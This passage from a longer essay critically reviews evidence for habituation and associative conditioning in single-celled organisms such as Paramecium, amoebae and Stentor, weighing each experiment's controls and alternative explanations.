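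Katz and Deterline also ran the whole experiment in the dark, and the effect still appeared, as Brette (2021) notes in *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*. This is hard to reconcile with Gelber's explanation, because cells that recognise a wire by sight should not be able to learn about it in the dark. But Gelber's own cells did not gather at the wire in the dark, which is hard to reconcile with Jensen's explanation, because cells that merely gather around leftover bacteria should do so without light. Perhaps the cells can learn to recognise the wire by touch if they never see it, but neither team tested this. The teams also used different measures, since Gelber counted the cells clinging to the wire and Katz and Deterline counted those near it.

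Gelber gave her strongest answer at a conference in Cambridge in 1964. She trained two cultures of 250 cells and one of 500, and kept three similar cultures untrained. She then gave one of the smaller trained cultures and its untrained match enough bacteria to make every cell divide, adding them at the side, away from where the wire had been. Ten hours later, she put a clean wire into each of the six cultures. More cells clung to it in each trained culture than in any untrained one, and the trained cells that had divided clung as much as those that had not.

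Leftover food is a poor explanation of this result. The bacteria would have had to stay concentrated in the middle of the culture for ten hours among cells that eat them. In the trained culture that she fed again, they would also have had to attract the cells more strongly than a much larger amount of food at the side. But there were only three trained and three untrained cultures, so even if training did nothing, the three trained cultures would rank highest by chance one time in 20.

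### The 2021 re-examination

By the time Gelber died in 1991, most reviewers either ignored her work or dismissed it in a sentence. Gershman and colleagues argue that she had "convincingly demonstrated" Pavlovian conditioning and that her critics' case was weaker than generally believed.

Some of these criticisms of Jensen are good. He changed the fluid and the amount of bacteria, so although his results show what can happen in such a culture, they don't establish what happened in Gelber's. His argument that food made cells stick to surfaces may also weaken his case, because Gelber's wire touched the bottom of the slide, and many cells should then have stuck to the slide instead of the wire.

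Their answer to the stirring experiment is less convincing. They suggest that stirring spread the bacteria through the culture, so the wire no longer signalled food. The cells would then have stopped responding for the same reason that Rescorla's dogs did not learn to fear a tone when shocks were just as likely without it. But stirring can only spread bacteria that are already in the water, which is the premise of Jensen's explanation. The cells would also have had to learn from a single stir, moments before the test, that food was now everywhere, whereas Rescorla's dogs had many shocks without a tone.

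Gershman and colleagues do not discuss the experiment that Katz and Deterline ran entirely in the dark. Brette considers this experiment perhaps more important than the stirring, and offers a version of Jensen's explanation that requires no memory of the wire. Feeding makes the cells less active, so they stay near the wire, and it also makes them more likely to stick to things. On this account, training strengthened feeding behaviour in general. This does not easily explain the 1964 result, because the untrained culture that received bacteria had also fed well.

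Judith Van Houten, a *Paramecium* specialist at the University of Vermont, also remains unconvinced. According to The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn*, she wrote to Gershman's team that Gelber's experiments were flawed and that associative learning does not fit what biologists know about the cell's physiology. The second objection is weak on its own, because a well-controlled demonstration of learning would be a reason to revise that account of the physiology.

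The effect is fairly secure, because Gelber's critics reproduced it, but its cause is still unknown. A good test would be to move trained cells into fresh fluid before lowering the wire. Another would be to run both sides' procedures in one laboratory, as Rabin and Hertzler did in 1965 for a different claim about *Paramecium*. One team had reported that cells forced to turn one way in a maze tend to turn the other way next, but a second team had failed to find this. Rabin and Hertzler repeated both studies exactly and found that the tendency showed up best in narrow channels, which only the first team had used. Gershman told The Scientist that his laboratory was planning its own *Paramecium* experiments, although its 2026 study, which Refractor describes, used *Stentor*.

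Even if Gelber's cells did learn, what kind of learning it was is unclear. Pavlov's dogs got their food whatever they did, but a cell that swam to the baited wire presumably got more bacteria than one that stayed away. The cells may have linked the wire with food, or they may have learned to approach it because approaching brought them more food, and her controls cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

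### Pairing a vibration with a shock

Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, avoided the problem of leftover food by using electric shocks. They trapped a single *Paramecium caudatum* in a glass tube ten millimetres long, with an electrode at each end and a loudspeaker underneath. The speaker vibrated the tube for four seconds, and a shock accompanied the last two. The shock always produced the avoiding reaction, a backward jerk followed by a spin, which the vibration rarely produced in untrained cells. The team counted a jerk or spin in the two seconds before the shock as a conditioned response.

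Over ten trials, responses rose in ten cells that received the vibration and shock together, but not in ten that received them separately. The team worried, as Rescorla had, that cells in the unpaired group might have learned that vibration meant safety. It dismissed this because another ten cells, which had unpaired trials first, still acquired the response once pairing began. But those cells improved less, with an average learning score of 0.385, compared with 0.699 for cells paired from the start. Learned safety would produce such a difference, but chance might also explain it (p ≈ 0.10, calculated from the published statistics).

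The next experiment largely removes this worry, because it used the control Rescorla proposed. Fifteen cells received 14 vibrations paired with shocks, while another 15 received 14 vibrations and 14 shocks on independent random schedules. The paired cells responded much more often before the shock was due (p < 0.01), and continued to respond more in ten further trials without shocks. Any chemical that the shocks released into the water should have affected both groups.

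The team also tested several other features of conditioning:

- **Extinction.** Ten trained cells gradually stopped responding when the shocks stopped, and began again when the shocks returned. Permanent damage would not explain this, and neither would exhaustion.
- **Retention.** The team stored five trained cells for 24 hours and trained them again. They did better than five cells that had been stored without training (p < 0.05). Mingee points out that this measures how well the cells relearned, which is a less direct test of memory than whether they responded before any retraining.
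- **Discrimination.** Twenty cells received vibrations of 300 and 500 hertz in turn, with a shock after only one of the two. Responses rose for the frequency that came with shocks and not for the other (p < 0.05). Because the frequencies strictly alternated, a cell could have achieved the same score by responding on every second trial. The team thought this unlikely, but a random order would have ruled it out.

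The vibration may not have been an entirely neutral cue. Brette explains that touch opens channels in the cell's membrane and sets off an electrical pulse, and the calcium that flows in reverses the cilia. Vibration is also a mechanical stimulus, so the training may have strengthened a weak existing response. That would make it alpha conditioning, the disputed kind that Abramson and Chicas-Mosier describe for *Mimosa*. The effect would still depend on pairing, since the cells on random schedules received just as many shocks.

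Scoring is a bigger concern. An experimenter watched for jerks and spins through a microscope, and the team admits that these movements were harder to see at 400 and 500 hertz than at 300. The team later scored videotapes independently and got similar results, but the paper does not mention blinding. In the first experiment, ten cells tested at 300 hertz, where the responses were clearest, showed no significant learning.

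This is nevertheless the best evidence of conditioning in *Paramecium*. Earlier attempts with shock or heat had produced inconsistent results. Brette, who doubts most of the other studies, accepts this one as a documented case of learning. Hennessey and colleagues wrote that the burden of proof now lay with those who deny that such cells can learn. That goes too far, because the result comes from one laboratory, most groups had five to 20 cells, and nobody else seems to have repeated it. The pea experiment also looked strong until an attempt to repeat it failed.

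The shock came whether or not the cell jerked, so this was Pavlovian conditioning. If the result is real, premise 2 of the reductio is true for at least one single-celled species, but the result is a counterexample only to the loosest definition of valence.

### Can a cell learn from the consequences of its actions?

The studies by Harvey Armus and colleagues look more promising for the stricter definitions, because whether a cell received current depended on where it swam. They put each cell in a small trough of water, with one half bright and the other dark, and gave it brief pulses of current whenever it was in the half that contained the cathode, the negative electrode. They had already found that *Paramecium* is drawn to the cathode and avoids the anode. In later trials without current, the trained cells stayed longer in the half whose brightness had been paired with the cathode.

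Mingee describes two useful controls. One group of cells received pulses at the same times as the trained cells, regardless of their position. These cells received as much current but did not develop the same preference. The team also swapped the bright and dark halves before the test, in case the trained cells had released something into the water that kept them in one place. The cells followed the brightness to the other side. In another experiment, cells that received current in the anode half spent less time there, and gradually returned once the current stopped.

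Brette has a simpler explanation for the cells trained to the bright half. *Paramecium* normally avoids light, but current makes it swim towards the cathode. A cell that the current holds in the light gets used to the light and then avoids it less, without having learned that going there has any consequence. Brette supports this with a later finding that the effect appears only if the cathode half is the bright one. The control cells are hard to reconcile with this explanation, since the same pulses should have drawn them to the cathode and into the light as well.

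It is also unclear whether the current was a reward. It changes how the cilia beat, which turns the cell towards the cathode. Mingee replies that the cells can still swim away, but Rolls's definition requires that an organism work for a reward, and a cell steered by the current is not obviously doing that.

Mingee repeated the task to find out how long the cells remembered it. She tested them immediately or after 1 to 12 minutes, and concluded that any memory lasted less than a minute. During the delay she kept them in the brightness they had not been trained to, so they would also have had time to lose any adaptation to light. Her study only weakly supports the original claim, because she left out trained cells that had not improved during training but did not select the controls in this way. This selection produced part of the difference between the groups at the end of training.

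Older studies tested whether cells could learn to escape from a tube. In 1940, French drew single cells into a thin glass tube and found that they took about 30 seconds to get out at first, but only about 15 after a few trials. Hennessey's colleagues later repeated this and found that the improvement lasted at least two and a half hours. Applewhite and Gardner could not reproduce the improvement when they cleaned the tube between trials, and suspected that it came from a substance the cells had left there. In an experiment on *Stentor*, the cells swam downwards more often with practice even when the way out was at the top, which is hard to explain if they were learning to escape.

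Rucker and McDiarmid came closer to instrumental learning in a 1974 conference abstract with Benson. They sucked cells into a tube when the cells were active in a drop of water, and the cells began to swim more slowly in the drop. Control cells, which were sucked into the tube at the same times regardless of their activity, did not speed up. But the control cells may have slowed down too, in which case the consequences of swimming would not explain the change.

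Armus's laboratory also tried to teach *Paramecium* a discrete action rather than a preference for one place, with the cathode current as the reward. *Shocking study finds it's hard to learn without a brain* (ncbi rofl, 2011), a post on Discover's blog, reprints the abstract. The researchers found no evidence that the 40 cells had learned the action, and suggested that such learning may require a nervous system. A single negative result cannot establish that, but Rolls's definition requires a more or less arbitrary act performed for a reward, and *Paramecium* has yet to show one.

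## Do newer experiments show conditioning in amoebae and Stentor?

The best evidence of conditioning in *Paramecium* dates from 1979. Since 2019, two research groups have reported conditioning in other single cells. A team based mainly at the University of the Basque Country worked with amoebae, and Samuel Gershman's laboratory at Harvard worked with *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long. Both groups saw behaviour change after presenting two stimuli together, but it is less clear that the cells linked the stimuli.

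### Amoebae that crawled the wrong way

*Amoeba proteus* is a large predatory cell that moves by pushing out part of its body and flowing into it. In a strong electric field, nearly every cell crawls towards the cathode, the negative electrode. Most cells also crawl towards nFMLP, a small peptide that bacteria secrete and that may indicate nearby prey. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) put these two tendencies in conflict, using the field as the conditioned stimulus (CS) and the peptide as the unconditioned stimulus (US).

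The team put four to ten cells at a time in the middle of a glass chamber, with the cathode on the right and the anode on the left. They added the peptide on the anode side. It reached the cells within two minutes and kept building up for at least half an hour. The training consisted of a single 30-minute exposure to the field and peptide together.

A camera recorded each cell's path, and the team measured its direction with a cosine:

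$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta x}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the straight-line distance between the cell's starting and finishing points, and $\Delta x$ is how far it moved towards the cathode. A cell that went straight to the cathode scores 1, and one that went straight to the anode scores −1.

During training, 53% of the cells crawled to the anode, where the peptide was. The team picked out 85 of these, rested them for five minutes in clean medium, and moved them to a chamber that had never held the peptide. When the team switched on the electric field, 82% of them crawled to the anode again.

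| Treatment | Cells | Went to the anode |
|---|---|---|
| No field or peptide | 50 | No preferred direction |
| Field alone | 50 | 0% |
| Peptide alone, on the left | 50 | 86% went towards the peptide |
| Training: field, with peptide at the anode | 180 | 53% |
| First test: field alone, only cells that went to the anode in training | 85 | 82% |
| Second test: field reversed after 3 minutes' rest | 50 | 58% |
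| Third test: field reversed after 30 minutes' rest | 25 | 56% |
| Control: field alone, cells that went to the cathode in training | 25 | 0% |
| Control: peptide alone for at least 30 minutes, then field alone | 50 | 0% |
| Control: field alone, then field reversed | 25 | 0% both times |

The second and third tests used cells that had already been through training and a test with the field alone. The team swapped the electrodes to check whether the cells were heading for the side where the peptide had been. More than half followed the anode to its new side, so they were responding to the field.

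The 82% is a share of selected cells. Of all 180 trained cells, about 39% went to the anode in the first test. The team also tested a related species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*. Of 160 cells, 62 went to the anode in training, and 71% of those did so again with the field alone, or about 28% of the original 160.

The paper reports that the effect lasted 44 minutes on average, but this average covers only cells that turned back during a test. In the first test, 43 of the 85 cells were still heading for the anode when the recording stopped, so nobody knows how long they would have continued. Some others turned back almost at once. The longest recordings ended 95 minutes after training, when eight of 25 cells were still heading for the anode.

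### Did the amoebae learn where the peptide was?

The experiment rules out some simple explanations. Leftover peptide could not have drawn the cells to the anode, because the test chamber was new. Neither exposure to the peptide alone nor an earlier half-hour in the field reversed the cells' response to the field.

The team also didn't just pick out cells that had always preferred the anode. None of the 125 cells in the two field-only groups and the peptide-only group went to the anode. If those cells were a fair sample, fewer than about 2.4% of untrained cells would go there, far too few to account for the result. A few odd batches of cells are also unlikely to explain it, since all 32 training runs supplied at least one cell for the first test.

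But these controls used the field or the peptide alone, or retested cells that had not responded to the training. No group received both stimuli without the association the cells were supposed to learn. Perhaps a field and the peptide together change how an amoeba responds to fields, wherever the peptide is. For example, an electric field can drag charged proteins along a cell's surface, and the peptide might change which proteins are there to be dragged. The change could wear off over an hour or so, as a memory would.

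De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge a version of this possibility. They write that exposure to the peptide may have switched some cells to migrating towards the anode, and that they cannot strictly call the result Pavlovian conditioning without fuller controls. The p-values for the tests after training are as low as $10^{-19}$, but they come from comparing trained cells with cells that had been exposed only to the field. This comparison shows that the training had an effect, but not that the effect depended on pairing the field with the peptide.

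A more informative comparison would put the peptide at the cathode during training. The amoebae should later go to the anode if exposure to both stimuli together reverses their response to the field, but to the cathode, as usual, if they learn where the peptide is. The pea experiment used opposite pairings for a similar purpose.

The cells that went to the cathode during training had the same field and peptide for the same 30 minutes as the others, yet all 25 that the team retested behaved like untrained cells. The team counts them as unconditioned and suggests that differences between cells, or damage, may explain why. But Pavlovian conditioning is supposed to depend on the pairing of the stimuli, not on what the organism does. The effect appeared only in cells that had crawled against the field, so the crawling itself may have changed them.

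Amoebae respond to light, so an experimenter could test this by using light to drive them to the anode without any peptide. If they kept going there afterwards in the electric field alone, neither the peptide nor an association with food would be necessary for the behaviour.

Cells that crawled to the anode met more peptide than those that crawled to the cathode, so the successful cells may also have learned from the consequences of their own movement. This would be instrumental learning, and would bring the amoeba closer to the stricter reinforcement definitions of valence, such as Rolls's. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer this explanation to a mere after-effect of crawling against the field. Amoebae also crawl towards attractants by nature, so the movement was not an arbitrary act that they had found to bring a reward.

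The procedure is unusual for Pavlovian conditioning. The cue is normally neutral at first, but the field already had a strong effect on the cells, in the opposite direction to the one they were meant to learn. The cue also normally comes before the US, but here the two overlapped throughout. The team points out that Pavlov studied simultaneous conditioning too, though in animals it usually produces weaker responses than presenting the cue first. The amoebae could have learned from the field where the peptide was, but not when it would arrive.

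### The follow-up with three species

In 2021 the team published a larger study, *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, of more than 2,000 cells from *Amoeba proteus*, *Metamoeba leningradensis* and a third species, *Amoeba borokensis*. They trained the cells the same way and again kept only those that had crawled to the anode. Of these, 78% acquired the new behaviour, which lasted about 40 minutes on average.

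The follow-up study is good evidence that the team can reliably produce the effect in more than one species, but it is not an independent replication, because ten of its twelve authors also worked on the first study. Its larger sample also doesn't make up for the missing comparison. If the field and peptide together alter an amoeba's response to fields for an hour, they may well do so in three closely related species.

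The methods give some reason to take that possibility seriously. The team tested the cells in the field for five minutes before each experiment that used it, and strongly advises others to do the same, because some populations ignored the field and some went to the anode without any training. The current also had to stay within a narrow range, 70 to 74 microamperes for *Amoeba proteus*, and the team warns that other settings give abnormal results. So an amoeba's response to a field can evidently reverse without learning. The preliminary test can screen out populations that were reversed from the start, but it can't show whether the training itself later caused a reversal without learning.

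The 2021 paper specifies the current used for each species, the 24 hours without food beforehand, the separate equipment for work with and without peptide, and the reasons for discarding about 9.8% of the experiments. These details should make the experiment easier to repeat than the pea experiment, whose paper did not identify its lamps or fans. *Amoeba proteus* is also cheap and widely available, but no replication by an outside laboratory is widely known.

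The mycologist Nicholas Money is less cautious than the team about the comparison with Pavlov. He cites the amoebae as evidence of the learning that Pavlov demonstrated in dogs, and compares them to shoppers drawn to a bakery by the smell of bread (Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*). He also quotes the biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who wrote more than a century ago that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would readily attribute pleasure and pain to it, as they do to a dog. Jennings was describing the ordinary behaviour of amoebae, not anything they had learned. If he was right, people may be confident that amoebae lack these states partly because amoebae are small. That slightly weakens a critic's argument if it relies on this confidence, whether or not amoebae can be conditioned.

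### A weak tap before a strong one

*Stentor coeruleus* anchors itself to a surface and feeds by drawing in water with its cilia. It contracts into a ball when disturbed, but habituates to harmless taps. In a 2026 bioRxiv preprint, *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*, Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman reported evidence of a more complex kind of learning.

The procedure resembles eyeblink conditioning in people and rabbits, in which a tone comes just before a puff of air. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the team let a few dozen cells settle in dishes for several hours, then tapped the dishes from below with a device. The CS was a weak tap, which at first made only a modest share of the cells contract. The US was a strong tap one second later. The team repeated the pair every 45 seconds, which gave the cells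 time to extend again.

Over roughly the first ten pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, and then the response gradually declined. Gershman told Refractor that the finding suggests individual cells can carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms".

The decline may look like a failure to learn, but association and habituation working together could produce it. Each pair of taps gives the cell another chance to learn that a strong tap follows a weak one, which should make it contract more. Each pair also gives it another harmless tap to get used to, which should make it contract less. Suppose that the probability of contracting at the weak tap after $n$ pairs is

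$$p_n = (b + A_n)\,H_n$$

where $b$ is the probability for an untrained cell, $A_n$ is the amount added by the association, and $H_n$ is the fraction of responsiveness that habituation has left. To take some invented numbers, let $b$ be 0.2, let $A_n$ start at 0 and cover a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.6 with each pair, and let habituation remove 3% of responsiveness each time. The probability climbs from 20% to a peak of about 55% after eight pairs, then falls to about 24% after 40. The association is at full strength by then, but habituation hides it.

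The cells may also get used to the strong tap. They would then have less reason to contract before it, just as a dog might stop salivating at a bell if it no longer cared for the food.

Sensitisation would produce the same curve. If strong taps simply make *Stentor* more excitable for a minute or so, the cells would still be excitable when the next weak tap comes 44 seconds later, and they would contract more often without having linked the two taps. The equation and the numbers stay the same if $A_n$ stands for this excitability instead of an association. Animals sometimes respond more and then less even to a single repeated stimulus. So the shape of the curve cannot show that a cell has learned an association.

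This is harder to resolve because the two taps differ only in strength. The weak tap already makes some cells contract, and both taps presumably act on the same touch-sensitive machinery. A stronger response to the weak tap would be alpha conditioning at most, and only if the increase depended on pairing the two taps.

### The control that the Stentor experiment needs

Refractor describes no comparison group, and the result can't be judged properly without one. The obvious choice is an unpaired group that gets the same taps, but not one second apart. But if the weak tap came halfway between two strong ones, about 22 seconds after the previous one, many cells would still be contracted and could not contract again. The unpaired group would then seem to respond less than the paired group even if neither had learned anything.

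Spreading the taps out would give every cell time to extend, but no schedule equalises both the rate of strong taps and the time from a strong tap to the next weak one. If the unpaired cells were on a 90-second cycle with the taps 45 seconds apart, they would get half as many strong taps per minute as cells on the original schedule, and so less sensitisation. If the paired cells moved to a 90-second cycle too, their weak taps would come 89 seconds after the last strong one, compared with 45 seconds for the unpaired cells, so the unpaired cells might be more excitable.

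Testing the groups separately from the training would avoid this problem. The experimenters could give one group weak taps followed by strong ones, another the same taps at unrelated times, and a third the strong taps before the weak ones. After the same rest period, all three groups would receive a few weak taps alone. Sensitisation should affect them about equally if they had received the same number of strong taps over the same period. If only the first group responded more than before training, an association would be the natural explanation. The rest period would have to be long enough for excitability to fade but short enough for any association to last, and such an interval may not exist.

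Experimenters could also test for an association by giving each cell two cues, such as a weak tap and a dim flash, and following only one of them with a strong tap. That cue would be the weak tap for half the cells and the flash for the other half. General excitability would increase the response to both cues, while an association would increase it mainly for the cue followed by the strong tap. Hennessey and colleagues did something similar with two frequencies of vibration in *Paramecium*.

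If the effect passes such tests, premise 2 of the reductio would hold for *Stentor*, with an unpleasant state in place of a pleasant one, since the strong tap resembles a punishment more than a reward. The taps came regardless of whether the cell contracted, which makes the training Pavlovian, and Pavlovian conditioning implies valence only on the loosest definition. (A contracted cell might feel less of a jolt from the strong tap, in which case contracting early would have a consequence. An experimenter could check by leaving out the strong tap whenever the cell contracted at the weak one, as with the dog that loses its meal if it salivates.)

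Wallace Marshall's group at the University of California, San Francisco, already has much of what it would need for a replication. The group has a model of how *Stentor* habituates and is testing the model with various sequences of strong and weak stimuli, according to Marshall in *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*. If a habituation model without association predicted a rise and fall for Gershman's sequence, that would be evidence against the associative explanation.

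### Light and shock

Gershman told Refractor that the result surprised him because there was no earlier evidence of associative learning in *Stentor*. Pairing light with electric shock would be another way to look for it, and the cue and the unconditioned stimulus would no longer be two strengths of the same stimulus.

Such an experiment would still need an unpaired group to rule out pseudo-conditioning. *Stentor coeruleus* also avoids bright light without training, so light would not be a neutral cue, and shocks could strengthen an existing response.

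Pairing light with shock may not produce conditioning at all, as Gershman's laboratory tried it with flatworms and failed. The team thought that ultraviolet light might be a better cue, because flatworms have receptors for it all over their bodies. But when Kelso and colleagues paired weak ultraviolet light with shock in 18 worms, responses changed by −0.07 per block of trials, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.08. It would be odd, though not impossible, for a single cell to learn readily from training that failed with an animal that has a brain.

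Brette says that many studies of learning in *Paramecium* and other ciliates, the group that includes *Stentor*, are hard to interpret because they lack appropriate controls. Some researchers also question whether procedures designed for rats and dogs suit microorganisms. In McGivernLab's *Events*, the organisers of a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh on *Stentor* and *Amoeba proteus* describe this question as unresolved. A half-hour exposure may suit an amoeba better than ten short trials. That would be a reason to change the timing and the stimuli, but a cell that responds to a cue because of sensitisation still has not learned an association.

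By that standard, the 1979 *Paramecium* experiment still compares well with the newer work. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the experiment did not rule out sensitisation or pseudo-conditioning. That seems too harsh, because a control group received as many vibrations and shocks, on independent random schedules, and responded much less. The 2019 amoeba study had no equivalent group. No one else has successfully replicated any of these findings.

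| Organism and study | CS | US | Controls | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium caudatum*, Hennessey and colleagues (1979) | Vibration | Electric shock | Unpaired and random schedules; two frequencies, one paired with shock | None known |
| *Amoeba proteus* and *Metamoeba leningradensis*, De la Fuente and colleagues (2019) | Electric field | Peptide that attracts the cells | For *Amoeba*: field alone, peptide alone, reversed field; no unpaired group or peptide at the cathode | None known; the 2021 follow-up came from largely the same team |
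| *Stentor coeruleus*, Doan and colleagues (2026) | Weak tap | Strong tap one second later | None described in Refractor's account | None known |

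## How well established is habituation in Stentor and slime moulds?

The best evidence that a single cell can learn is for habituation rather than conditioning. Habituation can't supply the critic's counterexample, but if a cell can keep a record of past taps for hours, then memory does not require neurons, and reports of conditioning in cells are more plausible. *Stentor* appears to keep such a record. Slime moulds may also keep a record of past stimuli, but they absorb the chemicals they seem to learn to ignore, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

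### Fatigue, lost sensitivity or habituation?

A contracted *Stentor coeruleus* takes about a minute to extend again and cannot feed until it does, so it would miss a lot of food if it contracted at every harmless disturbance. In 1969 David Wood found that anchored cells contracted less and less often as he repeated a mechanical stimulus. Cells habituated faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones, which fatigue would not explain (Rajan, Makushok and colleagues, 2023, *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*). Habituated cells also still contracted at a strong stimulus. The 2014 *Mimosa* experiment dropped every plant from the same height, so it could not test whether plants habituate faster to weaker stimuli.

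Wood also found that habituation depended on how often he had stimulated a cell, not on how often it had contracted. Work on *Spirostomum*, another ciliate that contracts when disturbed, supports this. *Theory of Protozoan Habituation* (Applewhite and Gardner, 1971) describes how it stops contracting in response to repeated mechanical shocks and regains its sensitivity within minutes. *The Role of Calcium and Other Cations in Sensory Transduction and Habituation* (Brunder, 1981) compared vibration with electrical stimulation, each given once every ten seconds. The cells stopped responding only to the vibration, so contracting every ten seconds did not by itself exhaust them.

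Wood later recorded the electrical signals in *Stentor*. A tap produces a small voltage change, called the receptor potential, at the cell's touch-sensitive channels. If this change is large enough, it sets off an action potential, a pulse like a nerve impulse, and the calcium that flows in makes the cell contract. As cells habituated, the receptor potential shrank while the action potential hardly changed. The cells could still contract, but a tap was less likely to trigger a contraction.

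This makes fatigue very unlikely, but the cell may have become less sensitive to taps, since Wood had traced the change to its sensors. In 2025 Deepa Rajan and Wallace Marshall proposed a similar model, in which taps inactivate receptors on the cell's surface. In an animal, a researcher can ask whether a change took place in the sense organ or in the nerves behind it. That distinction is hard to draw in *Stentor*, because it has no nerves and the same membrane detects the tap and starts the contraction.

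However, stimulating one part of the cell habituates the whole cell, so receptors elsewhere must change too, and they do not simply wear out one by one. *Stentor* also retains something after its response has largely recovered, which a temporary loss of sensitivity would not explain. Anyone who requires habituation to happen outside the sensors can deny that *Stentor* habituates, but its behaviour closely matches habituation in animals.

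### One cell at a time

If a group's average rate of contraction falls smoothly from 80% to 20%, each cell may be growing gradually less responsive, or the cells may be switching suddenly at different times. To find out which, Rajan and colleagues attached a dish of cells to a metal strip, jerked the strip down once a minute with an electromagnet, and followed each cell on video. They then looked for the point in each cell's record where its rate of contraction changed most.

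Twenty of 22 cells showed a significant change (p < 0.02), and none showed a second. A search for the biggest change will find one even in random data, but scrambled versions of the same records gave much weaker results. The evidence was less clear for gentler taps, because the timing of the changes fitted both a sudden switch and a gradual decline.

In another test, the team gave cells 30 taps and then a 15-minute break. After the break, 90% of the habituated cells were fully responsive again. The team also stopped a regular series to see whether cells would contract when the next tap was due. None did, so there was no sign that they anticipated the taps.

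### Faster the second time

Besides its work on conditioning in *Stentor*, Gershman's Harvard laboratory has studied habituation on a much larger scale. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) gave each cell 60 taps, let it rest, and gave it another 60. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart, and the rest lasted one, two, three or five hours. The team scored 100 cells for each of the 12 combinations of interval and rest, for a total of 144,000 responses.

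With taps a minute apart, a typical cell's probability of contracting fell to half its starting level after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, the probability had recovered to about 70% of its starting level, and halving it again took 36% fewer taps (95% interval: 17% to 51%). Individual cells switched abruptly at this rate of tapping, as Rajan and colleagues had found, but more gradually when the taps were two or three minutes apart.

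Researchers call this faster relearning potentiation, and Wood had seen it too. It suggests that the first series leaves a trace that remains after the response recovers. But if a cell has not fully recovered before the second series, it might seem to learn faster only because it starts out partly habituated.

Ramdas and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how fast the response fell from the same level in both series. As an invented example, suppose a cell needs four taps in the first series to go from a 60% chance of contracting to 40%. If it restarts at 60% after a rest and again needs four taps, it is only retracing the lower part of its earlier curve. If it needs two, something in the cell has changed that its chance of contracting does not show. In all 12 conditions, the second series followed a different curve from the first.

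One of the study's reviewers had also found potentiation and had long suspected that incomplete recovery might explain it. This analysis persuaded the reviewer that it does not. But the analysis depends on smooth curves that the team fitted to each cell's yes-or-no responses, and the team attributes an odd result in one of the 12 conditions to the shape of a fitted curve.

No cells in the experiment had the second series without the first, so in principle the cells might have habituated faster simply because they had been in the dish for longer. In that case, though, the advantage should have grown with longer rests, and it shrank. (The team has promised to be less definite about how potentiation fades, but nothing suggests that it grows.)

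It is less certain how long the ordinary memory lasts. After an hour's rest, cells had regained 70% of their starting response if tapped every minute, 47% if tapped every two minutes, and 33% if tapped every three. Animals recover faster from more rapid stimuli too, but in this experiment the slowest series also lasted three times as long as the fastest, which may have affected recovery. Wood had reported complete recovery in less than an hour. Rajan and colleagues saw most cells recover in 15 minutes, but they had given half as many taps as the Harvard team, which may explain part of the difference.

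### Habituation without new proteins

Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, found that two drugs that block protein production, cycloheximide and puromycin, made *Stentor* habituate faster and stay habituated longer. They had expected the drugs to impair learning, as they do in animals, which generally need to make new proteins to form lasting memories. They concluded that *Stentor* needs new proteins to forget but not to learn.

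A drug that made cells sluggish could also make them seem to habituate faster, so the conclusion depends on the treated cells contracting normally at first. The conclusion fits an older finding that *Spirostomum* can habituate without its nucleus, which contains most of a cell's genes.

According to UCSF, where Marshall's laboratory is based, each jolt lets calcium into the cell, which activates CaMKII, an enzyme that adds chemical tags to existing proteins. These may include the touch receptors. Neurons use the same enzyme to adjust receptors on their surface. Extra calcium in the water improved habituation, and KN-93, a drug that inhibits CaMKII, slowed and weakened it. But KN-93 also blocks certain calcium channels, so its effect does not show that the enzyme is responsible.

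Rajan and colleagues also found that habituation can survive cell division, with the daughter cells still ignoring the jolts. Beatrice Gelber had reported a similar result in 1964 for *Paramecium* trained to approach a wire, though her evidence came from very few cultures.

Other ciliates also habituate. The Marine Biological Laboratory reports that *Stentor stipatus*, a species first described in 2026 from a swamp in Massachusetts, comes to ignore repeated poking. Rajan tested it with the procedure she had helped develop for *Stentor coeruleus*. In *Studies of the contractile response in the Protozoan, Vorticella picta*, Taylor and Chiszar (1976) found that repeated stimulation made normal contractions less likely in *Vorticella*, which sits on a coiling stalk. The cells were taking less time to contract and uncoil again well before normal contractions became less likely.

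### Jennings's sequence and the wrong species

In 1906, Herbert Spencer Jennings described a more elaborate change in an anchored *Stentor roeseli* that he squirted repeatedly with carmine, a powdered red dye. The cell first bent away, then altered the beating of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Its response to the same irritant escalated, whereas habituation would have weakened it.

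In 1967 the psychologists Reynierse and Walsh tried to explain the sequence as Pavlovian conditioning, with a needle prod as the conditioned stimulus and carmine as the unconditioned stimulus. They could not obtain *Stentor roeseli*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, which swam away whenever they gave it carmine. Specialists came to regard Jennings's sequence as irreproducible. Wood said so in a 2009 message, which Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) quote in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*.

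Jeremy Gunawardena noticed the change of species. According to Scientific American, his two colleagues worked on the new experiment at night and at weekends, without funding. They got the right species from a pond on an English golf course, but carmine rarely provoked a response. They switched to tiny polystyrene beads in a solution of sodium azide, a toxic preservative, which did provoke one.

Dexter and colleagues saw all the reactions that Jennings had described, but seldom the whole sequence in one cell. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first. Of the 44 cells that both contracted and either bent or altered their cilia, 40 contracted after the other reaction. The team compared this with the even split expected if there were no preferred order. That comparison somewhat favours finding an order, because a common reaction will tend to appear before a rare one even if the order is random.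 Bending and ciliary changes also accounted for nine of the ten reactions seen before stimulation. Still, 40 out of 44 is a strong tendency.

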